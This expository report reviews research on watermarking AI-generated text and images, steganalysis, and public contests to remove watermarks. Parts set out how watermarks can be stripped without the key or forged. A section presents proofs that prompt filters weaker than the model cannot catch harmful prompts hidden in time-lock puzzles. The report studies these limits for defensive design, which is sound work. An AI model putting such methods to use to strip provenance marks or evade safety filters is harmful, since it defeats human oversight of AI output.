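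To watermark text with a pseudorandom code, the model uses a fresh string from the code in place of the random numbers that normally choose its tokens. The detector estimates those numbers from the text and checks whether they are close to a valid string. An earlier approach reused a fixed list of random numbers. That watermark lasted well, but it made the model favour the same words in the same places. Storing more lists made the answers more varied but slowed the detector, which had to check every list. Pseudorandom codes allow varied answers without slowing the detector in this way.

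Christ and Gunn prove that their watermark survives cropping, as well as random substitutions at any fixed rate below 50 percent, provided enough text remains. The limit is 50 percent in their simplified model, where every token is a single binary digit, because flipping half the digits at random makes the text completely random. The watermark also survives random deletions at any fixed rate below 100 percent.

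Christ and Gunn's proof needs a stronger assumption than one-way functions, based on a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Somebody holds a secret string of binary digits and reveals, for many different selections of its digits, whether the number of ones is odd or even, but some of the answers are wrong. Christ and Gunn assume either that finding the secret would take even very well-equipped attackers too long, or that both this puzzle and a related one are hard in a weaker sense. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (August 2026) still gives the first, stronger version as the basis for such codes. If somebody found a fast way to solve the puzzle, the proof that outsiders cannot see the mark would no longer apply.

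Watermarks survive random errors more easily than edits chosen by an adversary, so Golowich and Moitra (2024) aimed for watermarks that withstand a fixed proportion of adversarial insertions, substitutions and deletions. An attacker who can query the detector is even harder to resist. According to *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), a watermark can withstand such an attacker only if its code withstands one who can query the decoder. The paper also shows that robust, undetectable watermarks require pseudorandom codes in a formal sense, so designers cannot avoid the problem by choosing an unrelated method.

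Gunn, Zhao and Song extended the idea to pictures in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024). Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Their scheme uses a pseudorandom code to choose the starting noise. The detector estimates that noise from the finished picture, without needing the user's prompt, and then applies the decoder. If the estimate is close enough, the detector finds the mark. The researchers tested the scheme on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that it preserved image quality and was robust.

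Neither property prevents forgery. *Reject and Report* (2026) points out that an outsider can forge the mark from one marked picture, even though nobody can detect the mark without the key. A forger could then make a real photograph look AI-generated. The paper proposes changing the scheme so that the mark also carries a short summary of the picture's content, which makes a forgery evident. A developer can use this protection without hiding how it works, because it comes from the scheme's design.

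Each of these robustness guarantees covers only a stated kind or amount of damage. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) defines a code's robustness with respect to a particular way of introducing errors. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026), which considers attackers who query an image detector in batches, uses codes that work as long as no more than a set number of digits have changed. Real attackers have no reason to stay within such limits if a larger change leaves them with something equally useful.

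### Removing a mark without knowing what it is

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark weak if it withstands a specified set of changes, and strong if it withstands everything an attacker with limited computing power could do without seriously lowering the output's quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

One is that the attacker can judge how well an output answers the prompt, at least up to the standard of the model that produced it. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality at least a fixed fraction of the time, and that enough of these changes would lead from any good output to any other. This resembles shuffling cards, where after enough shuffles an observer can't work out the original order from the current one.

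The conclusion follows from the fact that the changes have nothing to do with the watermark's key. Once there have been enough of them, the output is like one that somebody produced without the key, so the detector flags it no more often than it flags unmarked material. In the simplest version of the theorem, an attacker's chance of success is roughly

(1 − false-alarm rate) / 2,

or 45 percent for a detector with a 10 percent false-alarm rate. The division by two is there because this version makes its assumptions only about outputs of at least middling quality. If they hold more widely, the chance rises to nearly 90 percent, the most that any attacker without the key could expect.

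The attacker in the theorem does not have the key, does not use the detector and does not know which watermark the model uses. The attacker also does not need a model as powerful as the one that wrote the text.

Keeping the design secret cannot fix this weakness. The work an attacker must do depends on how often a small change preserves quality and how many changes it takes to lose all trace of the starting point. Neither depends on what the developer has published about the watermark. Secrecy could still stop attackers from using a more efficient method that exploits the particular design, and Zhang and colleagues say that their general method may not be the most efficient one against any given watermark. Hiding the design can therefore add at most the difference in work between the general method and the best specialised one, which shrinks as the general method becomes more efficient.

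These results are consistent with the proofs about undetectable watermarks, because an attacker can remove a mark without being able to tell that it was there. Christ and colleagues prove that someone with a fairly strong kind of access to the model can remove any undetectable watermark, using a number of queries proportional to the length of the text.

The assumptions will not hold for all content. They fail when a prompt has only one right answer, though Zhang and colleagues reply that such an answer could not carry a watermark anyway. Even when a prompt has many good outputs, small changes may not connect them. For example, two computer programs may do the same job in quite different ways, but most small changes to either one would break it, so an attacker might be unable to turn one into the other without passing through programs that fail.

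The theorem also guarantees only that an attacker can remove the watermark while preserving the output's quality, not its meaning. A student who wants a good essay may accept a different one that would get the same grade, but someone who wants to pass off a particular AI-generated photograph as real has much less freedom to change it. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks remain useful for tracing an exact text or image, keeping AI-generated material out of training data and discouraging people who will not make much effort.

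The work the attack requires is harder to assess, because the theorem relates it to the number of changes needed but does not give that number for real essays or pictures. To show that the attack was practical, Zhang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small language model, to write news passages of about 200 tokens with three published watermarks. Before the attack, the average detection scores were 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 standard deviations above the expected score for unmarked text. Afterwards they were between 0.7 and 1.6, with the highest just below the usual threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

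GPT-4, acting as the judge, considered the altered passages only slightly worse. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference, they scored between −0.07 and −0.09. These averages include only successful attacks, so they may make the method look better than it is. The attackers' ability to judge quality was essential. When the weaker model that made the changes wrote 40 passages by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version every time. Zhang and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that attackers will benefit more than defenders as AI improves, because checking an answer is generally easier than producing it. Models have become much better judges of text since 2023, which makes their first assumption easier to meet.

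### Filters weaker than the models they guard

A prompt filter has to pick out harmful prompts among innocent ones, much as the prison warden has to pick out suspect letters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses tools from steganography to prove that in some cases no fast filter can do this.

Their main theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. For each such source, there exist a model and a second source, whose prompts make that model produce harmful answers, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The theorem covers only filters that let most innocent prompts through, since a filter that rejected everything would block every harmful prompt.

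The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are sealed messages that are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to open, even on many computers at once. A model with enough computing time can open a puzzle that a faster filter, which uses less computing, cannot. The filter cannot distinguish a prompt containing the puzzle from any other prompt.

The theorem covers every filter with sufficiently less computing power than the model, including secret ones. The harmful prompts do not have to be tailored to a particular filter, so concealing which one is running does not protect against this attack. The theorem would not cover a filter with about as much computing power as the model, but Ball and colleagues question why anyone with such a filter would still need the untrusted model. They conclude that a safety system needs access to the model's internal workings.

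Other theorems cover filters with much more computing power, but they assume that the model cooperates with malicious users. The model and the users might share a secret key, or the model might have a public key that is available even to the filter. The attackers then benefit from Kerckhoffs's principle, because the filter's owner can know their whole method and still be unable to recognise their prompts.

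Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them have a related limit. Ball and colleagues show that if a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, then for some models there are harmful prompts that also survive those edits when a filter makes them. Watermarks that survive more edits therefore strengthen the case against this kind of filter.

Inspecting the answers does not always help either. The researchers prove that for any model, there could be another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Their example is a business plan that saves money by subtly recommending that the business exclude certain clients. The formal proof is more artificial, since it defines harm in terms of a puzzle hidden in the answer.

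An obvious objection to these proofs is that their models are contrived. The model in the main theorem looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts, solves them and follows the instructions it finds. The theorem rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but it does not show that filtering fails for any model now in use. Ball and colleagues reply that flaws that once seemed artificial have later caused serious harm. In 2016, for example, a thief used one to take more than $60 million from a system built on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a reason for caution, though a single case cannot show how often such flaws matter. The theorem is most relevant to a company that puts its own filter around a model it did not train and cannot inspect, because such a company has the least evidence about how the model behaves.

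These theorems do not cover a filter's ordinary mistakes, which a hidden design may still make slower to find.

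## How steganalysis learned to tell which hiding tool was used

Proofs limit what secrecy can achieve, but they don't establish how long outsiders take to recognise a hidden design in practice. Steganography offers evidence on this, because researchers have published both new hiding tools and new ways to recognise them since the late 1990s. Detecting hidden messages, and often the tool that hid them, is called steganalysis.

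Steganography reverses the usual roles, since the person hiding a message relies on secrecy and the analyst attacking that secrecy may well work for the police. An AI company that watermarks its output is in the hider's position, and an outsider trying to work out which watermark it uses is in the analyst's. So when analysts learn to recognise a tool from the files it produces, that is evidence against relying on mechanism secrecy.

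The parallel is closer for recognising a signal than for removing one. Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, note that a watermark has to survive changes to the file, while a hidden message is usually fragile. A watermark's owner also doesn't need to hide that the mark exists. Their example of the oldest kind of steganography is a message tattooed on a slave's shaved head and hidden when the hair grew back. This worked until guards heard of the trick and could shave everyone who passed. Computer programs were meant to avoid this weakness by relying on a key.

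### Signatures of particular programs

The first programs for hiding messages in digital images left small, recognisable traces in the files. Johnson and Jajodia (1998), in *Steganalysis*, described comparing original images with copies in which a program had hidden a message. Many such comparisons revealed patterns characteristic of particular programs, such as an unusual ordering of the palette, the list of colours that some image files contain. An analyst who had catalogued these patterns could then suspect a hidden message and identify the program without the original image.

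Some programs left no pattern that the two researchers could predict. The researchers also warned that detection could become "quite complex" for an analyst who did not know the tool or the key, and said that nobody had yet devised a general detection technique. So in 1998, hiding the choice of tool gave some protection. But the programs were easy to obtain, and anyone with a copy of one could produce enough examples to learn its signature.

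Many of these signatures came from how programmers wrote the software and had little to do with the hiding method. Bell and Lee (2010), in *A Method for Automatic Identification of Signatures of Steganography Software*, blamed "weak implementations" and automated the search for such signatures across several types of media. A well-designed watermark could have the same problem if the software that applies it leaves an incidental trace in the file.

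### Statistical traces

Other traces came from the hiding method. A JPEG file describes each small block of a picture with whole numbers called coefficients. Several programs hid messages by replacing the last binary digit of these coefficients, a change too small to see. Their designers had assumed that the last digits were random noise, so replacing them with the digits of an encrypted message would make no difference.

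Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann showed in 1999 that the assumption was wrong. Provos and Honeyman's *Hide and Seek* (2003) explains why. Changing the last binary digit can turn a 2 only into a 3, and a 3 only into a 2. Suppose an image has 900 coefficients equal to 2 and 300 equal to 3. If a message fills them all, its digits are half zeros and half ones, so the image ends up with about 600 of each. If the message fills only half of them, the counts are about 750 and 450.

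The total stays at 1,200 throughout, so the analyst can calculate what a full message would produce without ever seeing the original. A standard statistic then measures how far the image is from that pattern:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count.

For the 2s in this example, the untouched image adds (900 − 600)² / 600 = 150 to the sum, the half-filled image adds 37.5, and the full image adds almost nothing. An unusually low total suggests a hidden message.

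The test works much better if the analyst knows the order in which a program uses the coefficients. Provos and Honeyman adapted the test to three popular programs in a detector called Stegdetect, which they tried on about 1,500 photographs from one digital camera.

| Program | Where it hid the message | Messages that Stegdetect missed |
|---|---|---|
| JSteg | In order from the start of the image | About 2 percent |
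| JPHide | In a fixed order, skipping some places at random | 15 to 60 percent |
| OutGuess 0.13b | In places chosen at random with a password | About 60 percent |

With JSteg, the signal stops where the message ends, so the test also reveals the message's length. JSteg has no key, so anyone who knows the program can read the hidden message. OutGuess was much harder to detect, even though its source code was public, because it used a password to scatter the message across the image.

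Publishing the test also helped people who hide messages. Provos wrote a later version of OutGuess that used spare coefficients to restore the original counts. He could do this only because he knew which test analysts would run. Stegdetect could not find messages hidden with this version. Keeping the test secret might have delayed that improvement.

The delay would have been temporary, because Jessica Fridrich and colleagues soon found a different trace. Hiding a message in a JPEG makes the borders between its blocks slightly more abrupt. They used OutGuess to hide another message in a suspect image and measured how much more abrupt the borders became. The increase was smaller if the image already held a message. On 70 images, 24 of which had hidden content, their estimates of message length were off by an average of −0.48 percent, give or take 6 percent. To use this attack, an analyst must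 identify or guess that the tool was OutGuess and have a copy to run.

### Searching three million images

News reports in 2001 said that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites. Provos and Honeyman checked by downloading more than two million images linked to eBay auctions and running Stegdetect on them. It flagged about 17,000, of which about 15,000 supposedly contained messages hidden with JPHide.

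Stegdetect reported only a likelihood, so the researchers tried to confirm its results by guessing passwords. Around 60 computers at the University of Michigan tried some 850,000 dictionary words at about 200,000 guesses a second. They found the test images that the researchers had planted, whose passwords were known, but no genuine hidden messages. *Hide and Seek* adds a million images from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. This time up to 230 computers tried 1.8 million passwords, including four-digit PINs and short phrases, and again found no hidden messages.

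Most of the flagged images were probably false alarms. Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is very rare. Suppose that 20 of the two million eBay images held messages and that Stegdetect caught 80 percent of them. The share of flagged images that really contained a message would be

16 / (16 + 17,000) ≈ 0.09 percent,

or about one in 1,060. An investigator who acted on the flags alone would almost always be accusing an innocent seller.

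Tests on the camera photographs had not revealed this, because Stegdetect raised no false alarms on them. At the eBay rate, 1,500 photographs should have produced about 13 false alarms. Provos and Honeyman attributed some of the difference to image quality, since many pictures on the web were much poorer than those they had used to calibrate the detector.

Finding nothing is harder to interpret, because there may have been nothing to find, or the hiders may have chosen strong passwords, kept their messages very short, posted them elsewhere or used other programs. Stegdetect missed almost every JSteg message under 50 bytes, about the length of a short sentence.

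A rough calculation shows how much the eBay search can rule out. Provos and Honeyman cite a study in which nearly 25 percent of passwords were open to dictionary guessing. If Stegdetect caught 80 percent of JPHide messages and a quarter of their passwords were guessable, each message had a 20 percent chance of being confirmed. With 20 such messages among the images, the chance of confirming none would be

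(1 − 0.8 × 0.25)²⁰ ≈ 1 percent.

If Stegdetect caught only 40 percent, the chance of finding nothing rises to 12 percent. The search is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread use of JPHide on eBay, but very weak evidence about programs Stegdetect could not recognise, including the newer OutGuess, which anyone could download. Provos and Honeyman argued that if many people were using steganography, some would have chosen the popular programs. That argument is reasonable for the general public, but less so for a careful group with its own software.

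### Targeted and universal tests

Stegdetect is an example of targeted steganalysis, in which each test looks for one known hiding method. Targeted tests don't need a large collection of training examples and can often estimate the length of the hidden message, but someone has to devise a new test for every method.

Universal steganalysis uses one set of measurements to detect many hiding methods. The analyst collects ordinary images and images with hidden messages, measures the same properties of each and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. *Hide and Seek* reports results for such a classifier by Siwei Lyu and Hany Farid, who used small pictures as the hidden messages. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the classifier detected 95.6 percent of OutGuess images when the hidden picture was 256 pixels square, 54.7 percent when it was 64 pixels square and only 21.4 percent when it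 was 32. JSteg images were much easier to detect, and the classifier caught 86 percent of them even with the smallest hidden picture.

Such a classifier detects that an image probably holds a message, but doesn't identify which program put it there. Pevný and Fridrich (2006), in *Multi-class blind steganalysis for JPEG images*, built one that did both. They measured 23 properties of each image and trained on messages of three lengths. An improved version, in *Merging Markov and DCT features for multi-class JPEG steganalysis* (2007), used 274 measurements and assigned images to one of six methods: F5, OutGuess, JP Hide&Seek, Steghide and two forms of model-based steganography. Pevný and Fridrich found it significantly more reliable than their earlier classifiers.

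Such detectors improved partly because analysts found a way to estimate what an image looked like before it was altered. *Steganographer Identification* (Wu, 2019) describes this step, called calibration. The analyst opens the JPEG, trims a few pixels from the edges and saves it again with the same settings. Trimming shifts the grid of blocks, which largely removes the effect of the hidden message but barely changes the picture. The analyst then subtracts the new copy's measurements from those of the suspect image, leaving mostly the traces of hiding.

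To choose among several methods, an analyst can train one small classifier for each pair of candidates and pick the candidate that wins the most comparisons. Six methods plus ordinary images make seven candidates, so the analyst needs 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 classifiers.

Mechanism identification means working out from outside which hiding tool or safeguard is in use. Rodriguez and Peterson, in *Steganography Detection Using Mutli-Class Classification*, call it critical to extracting the hidden information. In the eBay search, for example, each program stored details such as the message's length in its own format, and the password-guessing program Stegbreak relied on that format to tell whether a guess was right. Identification also lets the analyst choose which targeted test to run next. A general classifier can narrow thousands of images down to a few and suggest a tool, and the test built for that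 tool can then measure the message. Hiding the choice of tool therefore protects a sender only until an analyst identifies it.

### What it costs not to know the method

How much an analyst loses by not knowing the hiding method depends on whether they have seen it before. Butora and Fridrich, in *Detection of Diversified Stego Sources with CNNs*, tested both cases with a modern neural network and seven methods of hiding messages in greyscale images. They used large messages, about 3 kilobytes in a 256-by-256-pixel image, to make the methods easier to tell apart.

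In the first case, the network was trained on all seven methods but had to identify which one, if any, had been used on each image. It missed more images than seven specialist networks, each trained on a single method and adjusted to the same false-alarm rate, but only by 0.8 to 5.7 percentage points. As with Shannon's secret choice among known ciphers, a sender who kept secret which of the seven methods they used would have gained very little.

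Detection was less reliable for methods that were not in the training data. A detector trained on five methods missed 56 percent of images made with a sixth, called HUGO, while a detector specialized for HUGO would have missed about 12 percent. For a seventh method, the figures were 22 percent and less than 1 percent. In both comparisons, about 11 percent of ordinary images triggered false alarms.

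Detectors could miss even a poor hiding method if they had not been trained on it. Modern methods are adaptive, meaning they put most of their changes in busy parts of a picture, where traces are harder to find. Butora and Fridrich also tried an older method that spreads its changes evenly. A specialist detector missed almost none of these images, but detectors trained only on adaptive methods missed between 17 and 55 percent, depending on which methods they had learned. Adding the old method to the training set cut the share missed to about 4 percent.

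They describe an earlier case in which Pevný and Fridrich trained a classifier on a range of methods and found that it failed on a variant of F5 that altered the coefficients in the opposite direction. Other detectors caught this variant easily. Detectors that learn only what ordinary images look like are better at catching unfamiliar methods, but they are less reliable on known ones.

A new design can therefore escape detectors trained on other methods and still be weak, because the first analyst who obtains a copy or enough examples may find it easy to detect. Butora and Fridrich's network detected HUGO reliably when they trained it on HUGO too. An unpublished AI watermark could also turn out to be well hidden but weak, as the bank processors in Anderson's example did.

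Fadil, Couchot and colleagues (2016), in *Steganalyzer performances in operational contexts*, seem at first to have found even larger losses. They objected that researchers usually told the analyst the hiding method and message size, which a real investigator would seldom know. Using 2,000 JPEG images, they trained a classifier on one of three hiding methods and tested it on another. They scored it by the chance that it would rate a random image containing a message as more suspicious than a random image without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

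A classifier trained on the hiding method nsF5 scored 0.74 on J-UNIWARD and 0.75 on HUGO, the other two methods. Classifiers trained on J-UNIWARD or HUGO scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on the methods they were not trained on. Training on two methods at once did not help, as none of the resulting scores reached 0.7.

Ignorance of the method doesn't explain all of this. In another experiment, Fadil and colleagues trained and tested on the same method and changed only the size of the message. The scores for J-UNIWARD and HUGO were still between 0.50 and 0.52. The classifier could barely detect these methods even when it had trained on them, so hiding their names could hardly make detection worse.

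The better scores of the classifier trained on nsF5 are also puzzling, because they stayed at about 0.75 even when the messages in the test images were 20 times smaller, and smaller messages normally leave fainter traces. The classifier may have been reacting to some other difference between the two groups of images, such as how the researchers had saved them.

The study gives some evidence of how much not knowing the message size hurts detection. For nsF5, a classifier trained on large messages scored 0.79 on messages half that size. One trained on tiny messages scored only 0.54 on large ones, even though large messages should be easier to detect. An analyst who has to guess the size would do better to train on large messages, at least for nsF5.

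### Pictures from an unfamiliar source

Even an analyst who knows the hiding method can fail if the pictures are unfamiliar. The traces of a hidden message are tiny, and a different camera, compression setting or filter can change an image by much more. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2019), in *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis*, argue that no training set can represent every combination of these, even one made of random images from across the internet. Analysts call this problem cover-source mismatch. The "cover" is the image before anyone hides a message in it.

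They devised a way for analysts to notice this. The analyst trains one classifier to separate clean images from those with a message, and a second to separate images with one message from those with two. The analyst then hides a random message in a copy of each suspect image. If the first classifier classified the original as clean, the second should detect one message in the altered copy. If the first detected a message, the second should detect two. When the results contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

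Contradictions were much more common when the training and test images came from different collections, and their number helped predict how often the classifier was wrong. The check cannot catch an image that both classifiers misjudge in matching ways. It also relies on the analyst knowing the hiding method and the approximate message length, so it helps more with unfamiliar images than with an unfamiliar tool.

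Wu describes another approach, which compares people instead of looking for a known hiding method. The analyst measures many images posted by each of several people and looks for the person whose images differ most from everyone else's. This avoids false accusations caused by training a classifier on the wrong kind of picture. It has worked well against older hiding methods that do not adapt to the image, but someone with an unusual camera could also stand out.

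People studying AI watermarks have less trouble finding examples from the right source, because they can request as many marked outputs from the same model as a public service allows. But they may not have unmarked output from that model, whereas a steganalyst with a copy of a hiding program can produce any image with and without hidden data.

### What the analyst is supposed to know

Over time, researchers came to assume that the analyst knows nearly everything. According to Butora and Fridrich, the vast majority of papers adopt Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the analyst knows the hiding method, the source of the images and the size of the message. That is a safe assumption for people designing hiding methods, but it makes detectors look more effective than they would be in practice, because real investigators rarely know so much.

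The principle also needs adjusting for steganography. Read literally, it makes everything except the key public, including the original image. In *Kerckhoffs in Prison*, a 2024 paper from the University of Innsbruck, Beneš and Böhme point out that an analyst with the original could compare it with the suspect copy. For a method that replaces last digits, the comparison fails only if every digit of the message happens to match the digit it replaces. For a message of 20 binary digits, the odds of that are 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Researchers therefore usually let the sender keep both the key and the original image secret.

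Beneš and Böhme distinguish the kinds of knowledge an analyst might have. An analyst might be able to get more images from the sender's source, for example by using the same camera, or to run the sender's hiding program on their own images. An analyst who can do only one of these is still exposed to one of the two kinds of mismatch. Knowledge can also be partial, as when somebody leaks a thumbnail of the original image. Beneš and Böhme leave measuring how much each kind of knowledge improves detection to future work.

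It also distinguishes adding a message to an existing picture from generating an image or text with the message already in it, which matters particularly for AI. In the second case, there is no original to keep secret, and the two readings of Kerckhoffs's principle become the same. The analyst then has to tell one source of computer-generated randomness from another, rather than detect changes to a natural picture. The same is true of most text watermarks. The steganalysis of altered photographs is therefore a better guide to watermarks that a program adds to a finished picture than to those that steer a model's choices.

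Beneš and Böhme also argue against "blindly demanding" the principle in every experiment, since studying less informed analysts shows what would happen in practice. Organisers of steganalysis contests have done this by making the images more varied. In such conditions, a detector that does well in the laboratory can still fail when the analyst does not know about a new hiding method, the message size or the source of the images.

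Butora and Fridrich note that even analysts who know everything except the key and the original image cannot reliably detect a modern adaptive method in a single image if the sender keeps the message short.

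## Contests and trials that varied what attackers were told

Laboratory studies of steganalysis mostly test programs, while contests involve people, who can search patents, question colleagues and abandon bad ideas. In three public contests since 2000, organisers invited outsiders to remove watermarks without telling them, at least at first, how the marks worked. In two of these contests, people could also attack the marks with knowledge of their design.

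### SDMI's three-week challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies that wanted to prevent piracy, invited the public to break six of its technologies. Four were watermarks for music. For each of these, SDMI supplied one song with and without the mark, and a second song only with the mark. Entrants had to alter the second song so that it sounded the same but no longer set off the detector. They could submit attempts to an online detector, which told them whether they had succeeded. They received no documentation and no copy of the software that added or detected the marks.

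The contest ran from 15 September to 8 October. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Craver, McGregor and colleagues, mainly from Princeton and Rice universities, report that SDMI's detectors confirmed their attacks on all four watermarks. Human listeners then checked the sound quality. The team's entries against one watermark passed, but the researchers acknowledge some debate about whether their other attacks damaged the music too much.

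The team worked out one of the designs in some detail. Comparing the two versions of the song suggested the general kind of watermark, which gave the researchers terms to search for in patent records. They found a US patent, held by a company called Aris, that seemed to cover the scheme. They learned little new from it, but it confirmed that they were on the right track and probably identified the watermark's maker. The researchers considered Kerckhoffs's principle "doubly true when the algorithm is patented". Inventors have to describe an invention publicly to get a patent, so a company cannot patent a design and also keep it secret.

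The team did not need the patent to remove the mark. According to Craver and colleagues, one successful attack on the same watermark required little information about how it worked and taught them little more. They developed their attack on another of the four watermarks from their work on this one. Both cases fit Zhang and colleagues' proof that an attacker can remove a mark without knowing what it is.

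SDMI's rules made the task harder than real piracy in some ways. A pirate could buy a player and study it for years, while contestants had three weeks and had agreed to use the clips only during that time. The rules also helped entrants by giving them a marked and an unmarked version of the same song, which people studying an AI watermark may not have.

The team did not get a confirmed result against the two technologies that were not watermarks, but this is poor evidence that those technologies were strong. The online checker for one of them rejected even the correct examples that SDMI had supplied, and SDMI never repaired it. The researchers decided not to try the other because SDMI provided no music to analyse.

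Nobody who attacked the SDMI watermarks had the documentation, so the contest doesn't show how much secrecy delayed the attackers. For this team, the delay was at most three weeks.

SDMI also tried to keep the results secret. It offered a small payment to successful entrants who signed a confidentiality agreement, but the team gave up the money so that it could publish. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* quotes a letter of 9 April 2001 in which SDMI's lawyer warned that disclosing what the team had learned "could subject you and your research team to actions" under US copyright law. Edward Felten, a Princeton professor on the team, withdrew the paper from a workshop in Pittsburgh on 26 April. Farber (2001) circulated his withdrawal statement under the title *Reading Between the Lines*.

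By then an unknown person had leaked the letter, and Stereophile found a full copy of the paper on one of the websites that reproduced it. On 28 April Stalder sent the paper and some of the correspondence to another mailing list (Stalder 2001, *Lessons from the SDMI Challenge*). The team presented its work in August at a security conference in Washington. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this a partial victory. The legal threat delayed the formal presentation by about four months, but anyone who wanted to use the findings could read them within days.

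### BOWS before and after disclosure

ECRYPT, a European research network on cryptology, designed a contest called Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) to find out how much knowing a watermark's design helps an attacker. From 15 December 2005, entrants tried to remove an unidentified watermark from three greyscale photographs. In mid-March 2006 the organisers named the method, which its inventors had published in 2004, and kept the contest open for another three months.

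Entrants uploaded their altered images to a website, which told them whether its detector still found the mark and how far the image differed from the marked original. The contest measured this difference by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared difference).

Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255. The formula squares the change in brightness at each pixel and averages the results. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Entries needed at least 30 decibels, the score an image gets if every pixel changes by about 8 levels.

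The best average for the three images was 39.22 decibels before the organisers revealed the method and 58.07 afterwards. Since every 10 decibels stands for a tenfold change in squared error, the improvement is

10^((58.07 − 39.22) / 10) ≈ 77 times less squared error.

After disclosure, the typical change to a pixel fell from nearly 3 levels to about a third of a level. Despite this drop, the organisers, Mauro Barni and A. Piva, were not sure that disclosure had ruined the watermark once they looked at the rest of the results in ECRYPT's *Proceedings of the 2nd WAVILA Challenge (2nd WaCha)* (2007).

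| | Method hidden | Method published |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses used | More than 300 | More than 100 |
| Images uploaded | 72,074 | 721,734 |
| Uploads that succeeded | 13.9 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Entrants who removed all three marks | 10 | 17 |
| Best average quality | 39.22 dB | 58.07 dB |
| Best average quality, leaving out Andreas Westfeld | 39.22 dB | 36.76 dB |

One entrant, Andreas Westfeld of the Technical University of Dresden, produced the whole improvement. Without him, the best result after disclosure would have been worse than the best one before it. Nearly everyone else was within 2 decibels of the minimum. Fifteen of the successful entrants in the later months came from one French institute. The participants had also changed. Westfeld notes that the second half of the contest offered no prize, and the winners of the first half do not appear among its leading results.

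Westfeld's own scores rose even more steeply than the contest's. *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (Westfeld, 2006) gives results from just before disclosure that average about 33 decibels. But he had also changed his approach. He began his main attack on 24 March, about nine days after the organisers named the method, and it relied on querying the detector about 100,000 times for each image.

The limit on queries therefore mattered a great deal. At first, the organisers allowed each internet address only a few dozen uploads a day. Nobody removed the mark from all three images in the first six weeks, and in January the organisers raised the limit to 5,000, partly to let people try attacks of this kind. They lowered it to 3,000 at the end of March. Making 300,000 queries from one address would take more than 20 years at 40 uploads a day, and 60 days at 5,000. Even someone who started as soon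 as the limit rose would have had little or no time to spare before disclosure. Entrants in the second half could not make more queries per day, but they had three full months under a generous limit.

Westfeld had also discovered much of the secret before the organisers disclosed it. He had worked out which components of the images carried the mark, and their announcement confirmed this. But the detector's answers seemed contradictory, and for a time he wrongly suspected a different family of watermarks, partly because researchers in the ECRYPT network had recently been proposing such methods.

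He concluded that knowing the algorithm reduces the number of dead ends and could help an attacker choose the right approach sooner, but he thought the same quality "would have been possible without knowing the paper" that described the watermark.

### How much the BOWS attackers gained from the design

Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007), two researchers at the University of Vigo, roughly tested Westfeld's opinion in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*. They attacked the same three images twice, once using their knowledge of the method and once without using it. They did not compete in the contest because one of them sat on its steering committee, but they say they knew no more about the watermark than the organisers had published.

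Their attack with knowledge of the method produced an average quality of about 55.5 decibels. The other, a general attack that uses only the detector's yes-or-no answers, reached about 57.2, less than 1 decibel below Westfeld's result. So not knowing the design made the work longer but did not limit the quality they could achieve. Barni and Piva estimate that the general attack might take some weeks for one image if it starts with no information about where the mark is. Comesaña and Pérez-González calculate that an attacker who had located the marked components could speed it up more than fivefold. Several entrants had located them while the method was still secret.

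The comparison is imperfect because publishing the watermark's method helped the two researchers run the general attack. That attack needs a great many queries, and it let them rebuild the detector on their own computers, where the limit on queries didn't apply. They could do this only because the watermark's secret key was weak. They found it by trying values in increasing order, using a copy of the program that the watermark's inventors had posted online. The search took nine days on a shared computer, and the key was below 2¹³ (8,192).

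The organisers' secret also leaked. Comesaña and Pérez-González describe a French team that learned the name of the method during the first half of the contest through what the team called social engineering, which means getting information out of people. The team still did worse on every image than the winners, a Binghamton University group led by Scott Craver, who had earlier worked on the SDMI paper.

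Craver's group had worked out the watermark's design from the detector's answers before trying to remove the mark. *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) explains that this took only dozens of queries by hand, whereas the automatic procedures the group later developed needed hundreds or thousands. It was quick partly because the group knew which techniques watermark designers usually choose. The mark's unusual ability to survive some kinds of extreme damage gave further clues, and the group considers such excessive robustness a security weakness. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to hide a conventional design, because designers normally want a mark to survive as much damage as possible.

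Barni and Piva concluded that knowing the algorithm certainly helps an attacker, but that it mainly makes the attack faster and is likely to improve the quality of the result only a little. They made an exception for attackers who want to do more than remove the watermark. Someone who finds the key can read the hidden message or put a false mark on another picture, which Barni and Piva consider impossible without knowing the algorithm. In BOWS, Comesaña and Pérez-González could do this because they knew the method and the key was short. A company worried about forged watermarks therefore has more reason to care about a leaked design than one worried only about removal, although a strong key would protect it better than keeping the design secret.

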